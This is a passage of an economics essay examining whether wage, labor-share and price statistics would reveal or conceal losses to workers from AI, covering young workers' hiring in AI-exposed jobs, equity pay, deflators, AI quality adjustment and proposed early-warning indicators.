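| Average pay | $30.00 | $32.50 |
| Median pay (the middle of the range) | $30.00 | $40.00 |
| Average pay of the eight who stay | $32.50 | $32.50 |
| Average with both kinds of job fixed at half | $30.00 | $30.00 |

Average pay rises 8 percent while total pay falls 13 percent. The median is even more misleading here, rising by a third because the middle of the smaller group is now a $40 job. If the company still generates $500 of income an hour, labor's share falls from 60 percent to 52, so it reflects a loss that both the average and the median miss. But it doesn't show who bore the loss, since cutting all ten people's pay by 13 percent would have lowered it by the same amount.

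Average hourly earnings, the best-known monthly US wage series, can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs. The BLS calculates it by dividing employers' total payroll by the hours they paid for, so anyone who leaves the payroll drops out of both numbers. In April 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and shops, the BLS reported that average hourly earnings had jumped 4.7 percent in a month, though hardly anyone had received a raise. The average rose because millions of low-paid people had lost their jobs.

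The bureau's Employment Cost Index (ECI) reduces the problem by tracking the cost of a fixed mix of jobs, as in the last row of the table. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Wage Growth Tracker instead follows the same people, comparing their hourly pay with what they earned a year earlier and reporting the median change.

Both are better guides to whether employers are giving raises, but neither would count the two lost jobs as lost income. The Atlanta Fed's comparison includes only people with a wage at both dates, so it leaves out anyone who has lost a job and not found another, as well as graduates who never got a first job. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, all of these wage series could look healthy.

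### The evidence on young workers

There is some evidence that employers are doing this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups.

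Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4 percent.

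A shortfall this large among young workers would barely affect the national figures, which can easily hide a severe loss in a small group, as they did with Britain's handloom weavers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the exposed jobs, so the affected group is under 6 percent of employees. If they earn 60 percent of average pay, losing 19 percent of them would lower total pay by at most about 0.65 percent but raise average pay by about 0.4 percent. With output unchanged, the BLS labor share would fall by about a third of a percentage point, less than the bureau's revision to its estimate for the first quarter of 2026.

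The gap comes from hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them, and departures have fallen in both exposed and less exposed jobs. Many young people seem to have found work elsewhere, since growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline and left the age group's total employment down only 1.9 percent. The effect on their incomes is unclear. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but manages a shop instead still counts as employed but may earn much less.

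Wages differ much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little relation between AI exposure and base pay at any age. To check for a composition effect, they looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, though not only for the young. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear pattern. Young software developers were a partial exception, because for a time their pay grew faster than that of older developers. This may be a real case of the ten-worker example, if firms mostly stopped hiring lower-paid beginners.

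There are good reasons not to attribute the whole 19 percent to AI. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and adjusting for that halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from about 18 percentage points to 9. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, since AI could be hurting graduates because it can do what they learned at college. Young people's employment in exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. The gap has since grown well beyond its pre-pandemic level, though, which suggests that the fall is more than a reversal of the boom.

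I would worry more about the sample.

ADP's clients are larger than the typical American employer, and its data contain more jobs that AI can do. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. The comparable figure in the ADP data was 13.2 points. The survey data stop before the most recent growth in AI use, but they suggest that the national effect through 2024 was much smaller than the payroll records imply.

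Remote work is a rival explanation for weaker junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler analyzed 243 million records of new hires in four English-speaking countries. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that the link between AI and weaker junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the ADP data, their estimate fell only from 18 percentage points to 15. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, so the two datasets may cover different people.

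French evidence on hiring agrees with the ADP study. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), combines administrative records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed jobs. But permanent contracts also ended 23 percent less often in the most exposed jobs and 6 percent less often in the least exposed.

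These figures can't be compared directly with the American 19 percent, which measures how many young people have jobs, not how many get hired. Suppose a company has 100 young employees and used to hire 20 and lose 20 each year. If hiring and departures fell as much as they did in exposed French jobs, it would hire about 14 and lose about 15, so its young workforce would shrink by about one person a year. Its current young employees would hardly be affected, but young people looking for work would find more than a quarter of the openings gone. This fits the study's finding that firms using AI intensively had no clear difference in total employment from other firms.

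By contrast, Statistics Canada economists Mehdi and Frenette found in January 2026 that employment in Canada had grown since November 2022 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer Statistics Canada study reached a similar conclusion. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* adds that Canadian businesses have been hiring less regardless of AI exposure, which looks more like a weak economy than automation. Still, the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are having more and more trouble finding work, which total employment figures might not show.

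The Nordic studies disagree too. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that 35 percent of workers in Norway used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest rate in Europe, yet researchers using three methods found no evidence that AI had made young people particularly vulnerable. In Sweden, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026) describes falling youth employment in AI-related fields alongside rising employment of older workers, but attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to the economy.

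The American and French results make it fairly likely that young people's chances of being hired have worsened more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI, and the Canadian and Norwegian results suggest that this pattern doesn't occur everywhere AI spreads.

### Pay in shares

Very large gains at the top can also raise total pay enough to hide other workers' losses. At technology companies, much of the pay at the top comes as shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their base pay figures exclude bonuses and equity, which are largest in the high-income jobs most exposed to AI. Average hourly earnings and the Employment Cost Index also leave out gains on stock options.

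The national accounts, which supply the pay figures for the labor share, include much of the income employees receive as shares and stock options, but usually some time after the company grants it. Shares usually "vest", or become the employee's property, over several years. They generally count as wages when they vest, at that day's market price. Ordinary stock options count when the employee uses them to buy shares, but some options with special tax treatment may never count as wages. If employees keep their shares, any later rise in price is a capital gain, which is not part of national income.

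Suppose an AI company grants an engineer shares worth $100,000, and they are worth $1 million when they vest. The accounts record $1 million of pay, although $900,000 of it came from the rising share price. If the company is private, the shares may not vest until it goes public, so several years of pay can arrive in a single quarter. The labor share looks too low until then, because the accounts include what the engineer produces but not this part of the engineer's pay, and it looks too high when the shares vest.

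Awards like this could keep the labor share steady while almost everyone's pay stagnates. Imagine an economy of 100 workers who each earn $60,000, out of a total income of $10 million. Income then grows 10 percent. Ninety-nine workers get no raise, and the other, an engineer at an AI company, receives $600,000 in vested shares on top of the same salary. Total pay rises from $6 million to $6.6 million, so labor's share stays at 60 percent.

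| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $10 million | $11 million |
| Total pay | $6 million | $6.6 million |
| Labor share | 60% | 60% |
| Average pay | $60,000 | $66,000 |
| Median pay | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Nobody here has lost a job, so the median is the right measure of typical pay, and it shows that typical pay hasn't grown.

In "Human Capitalists", their term for employees who receive a lot of equity, Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan argue that the usual statistics miss much of this equity pay and that including it removes a substantial part of the long decline in the US labor share. This is a reasonable correction to the total, provided it doesn't count the same shares both when a company grants them and when they vest. If their argument is right, labor as a whole has kept more of the nation's income than the official figures suggest, but the added income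 belongs to a fairly small, highly paid group, and workers without shares are no better off than previously thought.

### Median pay and productivity

The labor share compares average pay with output per worker, so, as Bernstein points out, it could rise because the highest earners are doing better, even as low earners fall behind. The top 1 percent of American families receive about a tenth of labor income, according to Treasury estimates that the economist Justin Wolfers cites in the newsletter Platypus Economics. If they alone got a 20 percent raise and total income stayed the same, total pay would rise by 2 percent and a labor share of 54 percent would rise by about one percentage point.

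For this reason, Bernstein prefers to compare productivity with median pay. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close ties to labor unions, has made this comparison for many years. Its well-known chart shows the two growing together for a generation after the Second World War and diverging in the 1970s. Some versions replace median pay with the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, who are about four-fifths of private employees.

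The gap in the chart has several causes, which the earlier formula for purchasing power can separate once it has a term for inequality:

real median pay / output per worker = (median pay / average pay) × labor share × (output prices / consumer prices)

The new term, median pay divided by average pay, falls when pay becomes more unequal. Suppose output per worker rises 50 percent, median pay falls from 80 to 72 percent of average pay, labor's share falls from 60 to 57 percent, and consumer prices rise 8 percent more than output prices. Real median pay then grows only 19 percent. With the same output growth and only the fall in labor's share, it would have grown more than 42 percent. Most of the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real median pay therefore comes from inequality among workers and from prices, neither of which would appear in the labor share.

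Critics of the EPI's chart have mostly objected to these other two terms. They note that average pay, including benefits, follows productivity much more closely than typical workers' pay does, especially when pay and productivity are adjusted with the same price index. They also argue that nobody should expect a hairdresser's pay to keep up with productivity in chip factories. These are good reasons not to read the whole gap as money that employers have withheld from workers. But the gap still matters, because workers whose pay has fallen behind the average are no better off if the money went to other workers.

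The economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that median pay in the United States still tended to grow faster when productivity did. The gap between productivity and median pay therefore doesn't show that productivity has stopped helping the typical worker. Other forces, such as rising inequality, were widening the gap at the same time. This is moderately encouraging about AI, although the evidence comes from technologies that did little office work by themselves.

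Wolfers notes that over the past year weekly earnings rose fastest for low-wage workers, even as labor's share fell. This is evidence against the view that pay at the bottom is currently falling while the average rises. But weekly earnings cover only people with jobs, so these figures would also rise if employers hired fewer low-paid beginners. It would help to compare them with the number of people employed in the same kinds of work.

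Averages can mislead about losses as well as gains. Wolfers calculates that a fall of 5 percentage points in the labor share costs the average worker about $10,000 a year, assuming the fall does not change total income. The top tenth of families receive about two-fifths of labor income. If the loss were proportional to pay, and families had similar numbers of workers, workers in the top tenth of families would lose about $40,000 each and other workers about $6,700.

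### Contractors, hours and households

A company can also cut its labor costs by replacing employees with contractors. Average hourly earnings and the ECI cover only employees, so a designer who loses a salaried job and goes freelance is no longer counted in either. She may earn more or less than before, and she now has to cover her own health insurance and unpaid time between projects. The BLS labor share can't show whether freelancers' rates are falling, because BLS assumes they earn average pay. Payroll records such as ADP's also leave out independent contractors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they added part-time and temporary employees, but those results don't show what happened to people who left payrolls altogether.

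Hourly pay is also a poor guide to income if hours change. An employee who goes from 40 hours a week at $30 to 30 hours at $32 gets a 7 percent hourly raise, but her weekly pay falls from $1,200 to $960. A weekly earnings series would show this loss unless it covers only full-time workers, as the BLS's main median does. In that case, a cut in hours can remove her from the figures, and if she was paid less than most, the median rises.

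Most people share income within a household, which can soften the effect of a job loss or spread it to other members. Suppose one partner earns $60,000 and the other $50,000. If the first loses their job and the second takes on extra work worth $8,000, household income falls from $110,000 to $58,000, or 47 percent. A wage series would include only the second partner, whose earnings rose. As in the British family budgets, one person's extra earnings can be a sign that someone else in the family has lost theirs.

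Household averages have their own composition effect, which matters most for the young. Suppose a couple earn $120,000 and their daughter graduates. If she finds a job at $45,000 and rents an apartment, the family becomes two households with an average income of $82,500. If she finds no job and stays at home, it remains one household with an income of $120,000. Average household income is higher in the second case, although the family has $45,000 less to live on. Income per person correctly shows the family better off when she works, at $55,000 compared with $40,000.

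## Which price index would reveal or conceal a loss to workers?

Even when a pay series covers the right people, its real value depends on the price index. In the usual American comparison of pay with productivity, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts hourly pay for consumer prices and output for output prices. It reports that output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent. The gap between these figures reflects both any fall in the labor share and any difference in how fast the two kinds of prices rose. In this case, consumer prices rose less than output prices, which narrowed the gap, so the labor share fell by more than the gap suggests.

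### Separating the labor share from prices

Suppose money wages rise 4 percent and output per worker rises 3 percent. What happens to workers then depends on which prices rise faster.

| | Output prices | Consumer prices | Real product wage | Real consumption wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices rise faster | +1% | +3.5% | +3.0% | +0.5% | stays at 60% |
| Output prices rise faster | +3.5% | +1% | +0.5% | +3.0% | falls from 60% to 58.5% |

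In the first row, workers can buy only 0.5 percent more, although employers pay out the same share of income. A chart of productivity against real pay would make it look as if owners had kept the difference, the same mistake that cheap cotton cloth caused in the British estimates. In the second row, real pay keeps up with productivity, so the chart shows no gap, but the labor share has fallen by 1.5 percentage points.

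The earlier formula for purchasing power splits the American figures in the same way:

real hourly pay / output per hour = labor share × (output prices / consumer prices)

1.007 / 1.024 = (1.018 / 1.041) × (1.041 / 1.035)

The left side fell 1.7 percent. On the right, 1.018 is the growth factor for unit labor cost, and 1.035 is the growth factor for consumer prices implied by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' pay figures. The output deflator, 1.041, comes from the bureau's preliminary November release of *Productivity and Costs* (2026). By these figures, the labor share fell about 2.2 percent, or 1.2 percentage points. Output prices rose 0.6 percent more than consumer prices, which offset about a quarter of that fall.

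The split is slightly uncertain because it combines two releases. The preliminary figures alone give a smaller gap of 1.1 percent, made up of a 1.6 percent fall in the labor share and the same offset from prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) also lowered the estimate of third-quarter inflation, so the final output deflator may be a little below 4.1 percent. That would shift a small amount between the two parts of the split without changing the total, because the output deflator appears in both brackets and cancels out.

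Early estimates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) imply that the price of what the United States produced rose at an annual rate of about 6.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.8 percent for what it bought. Energy probably explains the difference. Haver Analytics' *U.S. GDP Increased 1.5% in Q2* (2026) attributes the quarter's surge in GDP inflation to the jump in energy prices after the conflict with Iran escalated. The United States exports a lot of oil and gas, so expensive fuel raises the value of its output as well as what drivers pay, but very little of that extra value goes to wages.

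Over a longer period, prices have moved against workers. The November tables allow the same calculation from 2017:

| | Output per hour | Real hourly pay | Labor share | Output prices relative to consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to Q3 2026 | +2.4% | +0.7% | −2.2% | +0.6% |
| 2017 to Q3 2026 | +21.9% | +10.8% | −6.3% | −3.1% |

Since 2017, consumer prices have risen 37 percent and output prices 33 percent. This difference accounts for about a third of the gap between productivity and real pay, and the fall in labor's share of income accounts for about two-thirds.

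Revisions to pay data can matter more than the choice between the two price indexes. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that real hourly pay had fallen 0.1 percent over the year to the second quarter. In November, it revised that figure to a 1.1 percent rise. The implied growth in consumer prices was 3.8 percent in both reports, so the whole revision came from new estimates of what employers had paid.

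### Why AI is hard to price

Price indexes work best when a shop sells the same item month after month. A chatbot subscription may cost $20 a month for two years while the model behind it improves greatly. Statisticians can treat it as the same product and record no change in price, or they can count the improvement as a price cut and decide how large that cut was.

Bundling creates the opposite problem. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price from $10 a month to $13. Adjusted for quality, the price has risen 30 percent if the assistant is worthless and not at all if it is worth $3. But the assistant may be worth $10 to one customer and nothing to another, who can no longer buy the old version. The second customer's cost of living rises by the full $3 a month, and an adjustment based on the average customer would hide that increase.

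To account for changes in quality, statisticians use hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates what the same bundle would cost later. On Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor explains that the official price of a computer, adjusted this way, fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, though few people in 2018 wanted a 2005 computer. The consumer price index (CPI) has no explicit hedonic adjustment for software.

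Hoenig (2026), in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*, reports that the CPI for computer software and accessories rose a record 17 percent in the year to June 2026. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, describe the category's contribution to core inflation, which excludes food and energy, as unprecedented between November 2025 and March 2026. Their figures come from the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the BEA compiles partly from BLS prices. In *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data* (2026), core PCE inflation over the four months to March was 4.35 percent at an annual rate, and each correction the researchers tried lowered it.

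If the 17 percent rise includes payment for better software, it overstates inflation and understates real pay. But it barely affects the CPI, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses to adjust pay for inflation. Software and accessories made up 0.027 percent of the CPI basket in December 2024, according to the BLS, so a 17 percent rise in their prices adds less than 0.005 percentage points to inflation. All information technology, including phones and internet service, made up 1.644 percent. If all of it had become free, the CPI would have been about 1.6 percent lower, slightly less than one year's gap between productivity and real pay.

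The CPI basket leaves out free services, since households spend nothing on them, and it can be slow to include new services. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1999 that the official price index for telecommunications had overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it ignored mobile phones for so long. A household that switches from a paid tutor to a free chatbot may be better off, but the CPI would record only changes in the price of tutoring.

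### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, made the most ambitious attempt to correct for AI's improving quality. They used the electricity consumption of US data centers to estimate how many hours each type of AI chip ran, then multiplied those hours by rental prices. By this method, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or more than 140 percent a year. Physical computing capacity grew faster, by over 200 percent a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

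They then adjusted for better models. For AI that customers use, they tracked the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price of a given amount of text fell about 97 percent a year. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell more slowly, by about 94 percent a year. For training, they used an earlier estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

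With these adjustments, the output of AI in use grew roughly 39-fold a year and training output nearly ninefold. Korinek and McKelvey had little data on how companies divide their computing between the two, so they assumed an even split and averaged the growth rates, which gives growth of over 2,000 percent a year. The Fisher formula, which they use elsewhere in the paper and the BEA uses for GDP, would give about 1,750 percent from the same figures. As with the British cost-of-living indexes, the choice of formula matters most when relative prices change a lot.

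Growth of 2,000 percent is hard to translate into anyone's living standards. Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", the value of AI services and training minus inputs such as electricity. In 2025 it was about $250 billion at that year's prices but $31 trillion at 2023 prices, close to the income of the entire United States. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use so much of it because it became cheap, and many of the added uses are probably worth little more than they cost. Taylor similarly objects that extra speed and power are worth less to users beyond some point.

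Korinek and McKelvey see three problems with the current accounts. First, the accounts scatter AI across industries such as cloud computing and software publishing, which hides the sector as a whole. Second, the official price indexes adjust too little for quality. Statisticians regard a quality-adjusted price fall of 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional in fast-moving technology industries, and that is far below 94 percent. Third, most AI services are inputs that other businesses buy, so they cancel out in the calculation of GDP. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to build a "satellite" account for AI alongside the main one.

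They don't claim that the error is large enough today to change headline GDP much. As an upper bound, they calculate that growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output. That bound seems far too high for now. A law firm that uses a better model doesn't automatically produce better contracts, and if it handles more cases for the same fee, the national accounts already include the extra work.

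Unlike counting more AI spending as investment, even a correction that large would not change the labor share. It would lower the output deflator and raise real output by the same proportion, leaving the money value of output, and the wages paid out of it, as they were. Here is what adding 4 percent to real output would do to the past year's figures, assuming that none of the improved products were things households buy:

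| Change over the year | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +2.4% | +6.5% |
| Real product wage | +0.1% | +4.1% |
| Real consumption wage | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Labor share | −2.2% | −2.2% |

The correction raises productivity and the product wage together, but the gap between productivity and what workers can buy grows from 1.7 to 5.8 points. People would probably read the wider gap as evidence that workers were losing more to AI, even though only the output deflator had changed. If households bought the improved products in the same proportion as other buyers, a consistent correction would also lower consumer prices, and real pay would rise by 4.7 percent. But information technology has far too small a weight in the CPI for real pay to rise that much.

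### Have AI-using industries cut their prices?

Workers could also gain from AI indirectly, if businesses that use it charge less. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, looked for this in the BEA's accounts for 61 private industries. They used a Census Bureau survey to identify the quarter of sectors that used AI most, which contain 11 of the industries. They then compared price and cost changes in those 11 with changes in the other 50 during 2022 and 2023. Output prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the earlier pattern would predict.

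Prices in the AI-intensive industries still rose, by an average of 1.2 percent a year before 2022 and 2.3 percent afterwards. In the other industries, average price growth rose from 2.2 percent to 5.6 percent, and the result comes entirely from that larger acceleration. Those other industries include most of the ones that food, fuel and shipping costs hit hardest in 2022, so inflation in those years could have produced much of the difference even without AI. ChatGPT also wasn't available until November 2022. Highfill and Samuels say that they have not shown cause and effect.

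Their results on costs bear more directly on the labor share. They measured labor's share of gross output, an industry's total sales before subtracting the cost of materials and bought-in services. In the AI-intensive industries, this share fell 0.9 percentage points a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with 0.1 points a year earlier. In other industries it rose slightly. The decline was larger for workers with degrees than for those without.

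Highfill and Samuels also divide the growth in each industry's prices into contributions from labor, capital and other inputs, with productivity growth as the remainder. Relative to the other industries, labor's contribution fell by 1.1 percentage points a year and capital's rose by 1.0. The estimate for capital is imprecise, but if it is correct, the rise in capital's contribution nearly offset the fall in labor's. Almost all of the slower price growth would then come from higher productivity, and the money no longer going to wages would have gone to the owners of capital rather than to customers through lower prices.

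Two years of data from 11 industries can't establish this. If the pattern continued, workers would lose part of their share of income and recover some of that loss through lower prices, but only to the extent that they buy what these industries sell. Highfill and Samuels conclude that the accounts need figures on each industry's spending on AI, and price indexes that hold AI's quality constant.

### Whose cost of living?

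A single consumer price index can conceal a loss among households that buy different things. Suppose two households both get a 4 percent raise while technology becomes cheaper and rent, electricity and care become more expensive. The household that spends a larger share of its budget on rent, electricity and care may be able to buy less than before, even if the index rises by less than 4 percent.

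| | Price change | Low-paid household's budget | High-paid household's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent and electricity | +6% | 40% | 10% |
| Child care and elder care | +5% | 10% | 5% |
| Electronics and software | −10% | 2% | 8% |
| Everything else | +2% | 48% | 77% |
| Household's cost of living | | +3.7% | +1.6% |
| Real value of the raise | | +0.3% | +2.4% |

The CPI weights each product by total spending, so households that spend more count for more. If the high-paid household spends four times as much as the low-paid one, the combined index rises 2.0 percent, and both raises appear to be worth 2.0 percent after inflation. Higher prices have in fact erased almost all of the low-paid household's raise, but no national real wage series would show this.

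AI could contribute to this pattern. Data centers use a lot of electricity, which may raise other customers' bills. Software also can't yet do most of the work of looking after a toddler, so care would become more expensive relative to things that AI makes cheaply. That wouldn't be purely a loss to workers, because the price of care largely goes to pay the people who provide it.

Housing is a harder case because the CPI includes the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes. When rents rise, homeowners' measured cost of living rises even if they have a fixed mortgage and pay no more than before, whereas tenants do pay more. How a rent increase affects a worker therefore depends on whether they own their home, which a wage series doesn't record.

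The BLS has produced experimental price indexes for different income groups, but it adjusts its main pay series with one index for everyone. This could distort the finding that low-wage workers' earnings have recently risen fastest, since the prices they pay may have risen faster too. KPMG's *Consumers & AI drive growth; trade gap widens* (2026) found that low- and middle-income households cut back in the second quarter of 2026 while the very rich kept spending freely. That is consistent with pressure from fuel prices, but it doesn't measure inflation by income.

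Using the PCE index instead of the CPI would not solve this, because it also averages over everyone, and it isn't consistently higher or lower than the CPI. PIMCO's *US inflation measures tell two different stories* argues that the CPI can understate inflation because it gives less weight to technology that AI demand has made more expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, however, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of about 6.0 percent in the CPI-based BLS pay calculation and 5.3 percent in the PCE index, probably because fuel has a larger weight in the CPI. Real pay fell that quarter on either index, but by about 0.7 percentage points less on the PCE index.

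### Missing prices

A price index also depends on statisticians collecting the prices. In 2025 the BLS suspended collection in a few cities because it lacked the resources. The federal government then shut down for 43 days that autumn, and the BLS could not go back and collect most of October's prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had to estimate the missing data. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* notes that the shutdown also delayed the BLS productivity figures by two months.

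The missing October 2025 prices matter little for the figures for the year to the third quarter of 2026, which start before the shutdown. They will matter more for the next release, due in February 2027, which will compare the fourth quarter of 2026 with the fourth quarter of 2025. If the estimate for October was 0.3 percent too low, the average for that quarter would be 0.1 percent too low. Inflation over the following year would then look 0.1 percentage points too high, and real pay growth 0.1 points too low.

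Errors in rent could last longer because the BLS checks the rent on each home in its sample only every six months, so a missed visit in October can distort the index until April. These errors are small compared with the recent revisions to pay, but they could determine whether real wages appear to rise or fall in a year when they barely change. The errors don't directly affect the labor share.

### Do free AI services make up for slow pay growth?

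Optimists can reasonably argue that workers are better off than their pay suggests, because they now have AI tools that hardly appear in any price index. Korinek and McKelvey think AI is probably worth far more to consumers than AI companies earn from them. Many people pay nothing for these tools and still benefit, for example by getting help with a tax form or a medical letter.

The gain would have to be very large to close the gap with productivity. For a worker on $60,000 a year, 1.7 percent is about $1,000, so AI's value to that worker, beyond what they paid for it, would have to rise by that much in a year. Across the economy, 1.7 percent of employees' pay is roughly $275 billion. Korinek and McKelvey value all US AI services in 2025, including those sold to businesses, at $164 billion. A gain of that size in one year seems unlikely, even though consumers can value a service at well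 over its price. It would also have to be repeated every year that pay fell behind by as much.

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. Productivity growth slowed in the 2000s just as free search, maps and video spread, and some suspected that the statistics missed the benefits. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, and separately Chad Syverson, concluded that the mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey accept this but think AI may eventually be different, because the benefits of earlier technologies depended on people having the time and attention to use them, whereas AI might replace the people. That is a good reason to expect larger errors in measured output, but a much weaker reason to expect workers to receive the uncounted gains, since the same change would also reduce demand for their work.

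Anyone who counts the free benefits should also count the losses that price indexes miss. If a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot and keeps its fees the same, the CPI will probably record no change, though some customers will find the service worse. Feinstein tried to include such losses when he allowed for dirt and disease in British towns.

Free services also go to everyone, so they can't make up for losses that fall on a few people. A copywriter who loses a $60,000 salary to AI gets the same free chatbot as a colleague who keeps hers. Economists could measure how much it is worth to each of them by offering people money to give up AI tools for a month and seeing what they accept. They would need to break down the results by income and by whether people had lost work, because an average would mostly reflect people whose jobs were safe.

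## Which indicators would give early warning?

No single statistic is likely to give a useful warning, meaning one that comes while losses are still confined to a few trades or age groups. The labor share covers everyone but moves late. Pay series can move sooner, but they leave out people who have lost their jobs. It makes more sense to watch several measures with different weaknesses and decide in advance how to read them together.

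Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes two sets of indicators that could give early warning. The Canaries Dashboard tracks monthly employment by age and exposure to AI. The other set covers 12 possible signs of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two was capital's share of income, which would approach 100 percent if machines replaced most human work. But the lab says that share has long been rising, so it could keep showing "strong evidence" even if AI had no effect.

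The table proposes a smaller set of indicators that focuses on workers' income. No agency publishes it as a whole.

| Indicator | Source and frequency | Publication lag | Usual revision | Would catch first | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate labor share, net of depreciation and indirect taxes | BEA, quarterly | About 8 weeks, longer for the fourth quarter | A few tenths of a point; up to about 1 point at annual updates | A broad shift from pay to profits | Owners report their pay as profit, or chips wear out faster than assumed |
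| Real median pay, with a consumer and an output deflator | BLS, quarterly | 3 to 5 weeks | Small for pay, larger for the output deflator | Stagnation in the middle | Low-paid workers lose their jobs |
| Pay of continuing workers, by occupation | Atlanta Fed, monthly | About 2 weeks | Small, but the samples are noisy | Smaller raises | People who lose their jobs drop out |
| Hiring and starting pay of young people in exposed occupations | ADP and Stanford, monthly for employment only | 1 to 2 months | About 2 points when the method changes | Fewer openings for beginners | A hiring boom ends, or small firms behave differently |
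| Piece and contract rates in trades AI enters | No regular series; freelance marketplaces and agencies could supply one | Possibly weeks | Unknown | Weaker demand for freelancers | Workers get faster, or only the hard jobs remain |
| Household income and spending by income group | BEA and BLS, annual | About a year | Can be large for top incomes | Lost hours and lost second incomes | Relatives work more to make up for lost pay |
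| AI use by industry | Census Bureau, every two weeks | About 3 weeks | Small, but new wording breaks the series | Where to look next | Firms use AI without replacing anyone |

The revisions in the first row are those of the BLS labor share, which uses much the same pay data.

If each of the seven indicators wrongly signals trouble one year in ten, and their errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is 52 percent (1 − 0.9^7), and the chance of two or more is 15 percent. One bad reading is therefore a reason to look more closely, and two from different data sources are a reason to worry. But a recession would move several indicators at once, so agreement between them doesn't show that AI is responsible.

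### The hard cases

The net corporate share is:

employees' pay / (corporate value added − depreciation − taxes on production and imports)

This version avoids most of the distortions from self-employment, short-lived chips and tariffs. The denominator still includes corporate income tax, so a change in the tax rate doesn't move the share by itself. This indicator is better for confirming a loss than detecting one, because even the 19 percent shortfall in young people's employment would lower a national labor share by only about a third of a percentage point.

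Using two deflators for median pay helps show why it is stagnating. If it stagnates only when adjusted for consumer prices, the cause is probably higher rent, food or fuel prices. If it stagnates on both measures while productivity grows, typical workers are falling behind owners or better-paid colleagues.

Continuing workers' pay is free of most composition effects, but it may change late. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted employment but hardly changed base pay. The Atlanta Fed's sample is also too small to track a single occupation. Payroll companies could improve on it at little cost by publishing raises for people who stay in the same detailed occupation.

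Freelance rates are the biggest gap in the data. The main US wage series exclude freelancers, and tax forms record what a client paid in a year but not how many words or drawings the client bought. Someone would have to collect prices for fixed pieces of work, such as translating 1,000 words of a contract. These prices could react within weeks because freelancers negotiate a new price for each job.

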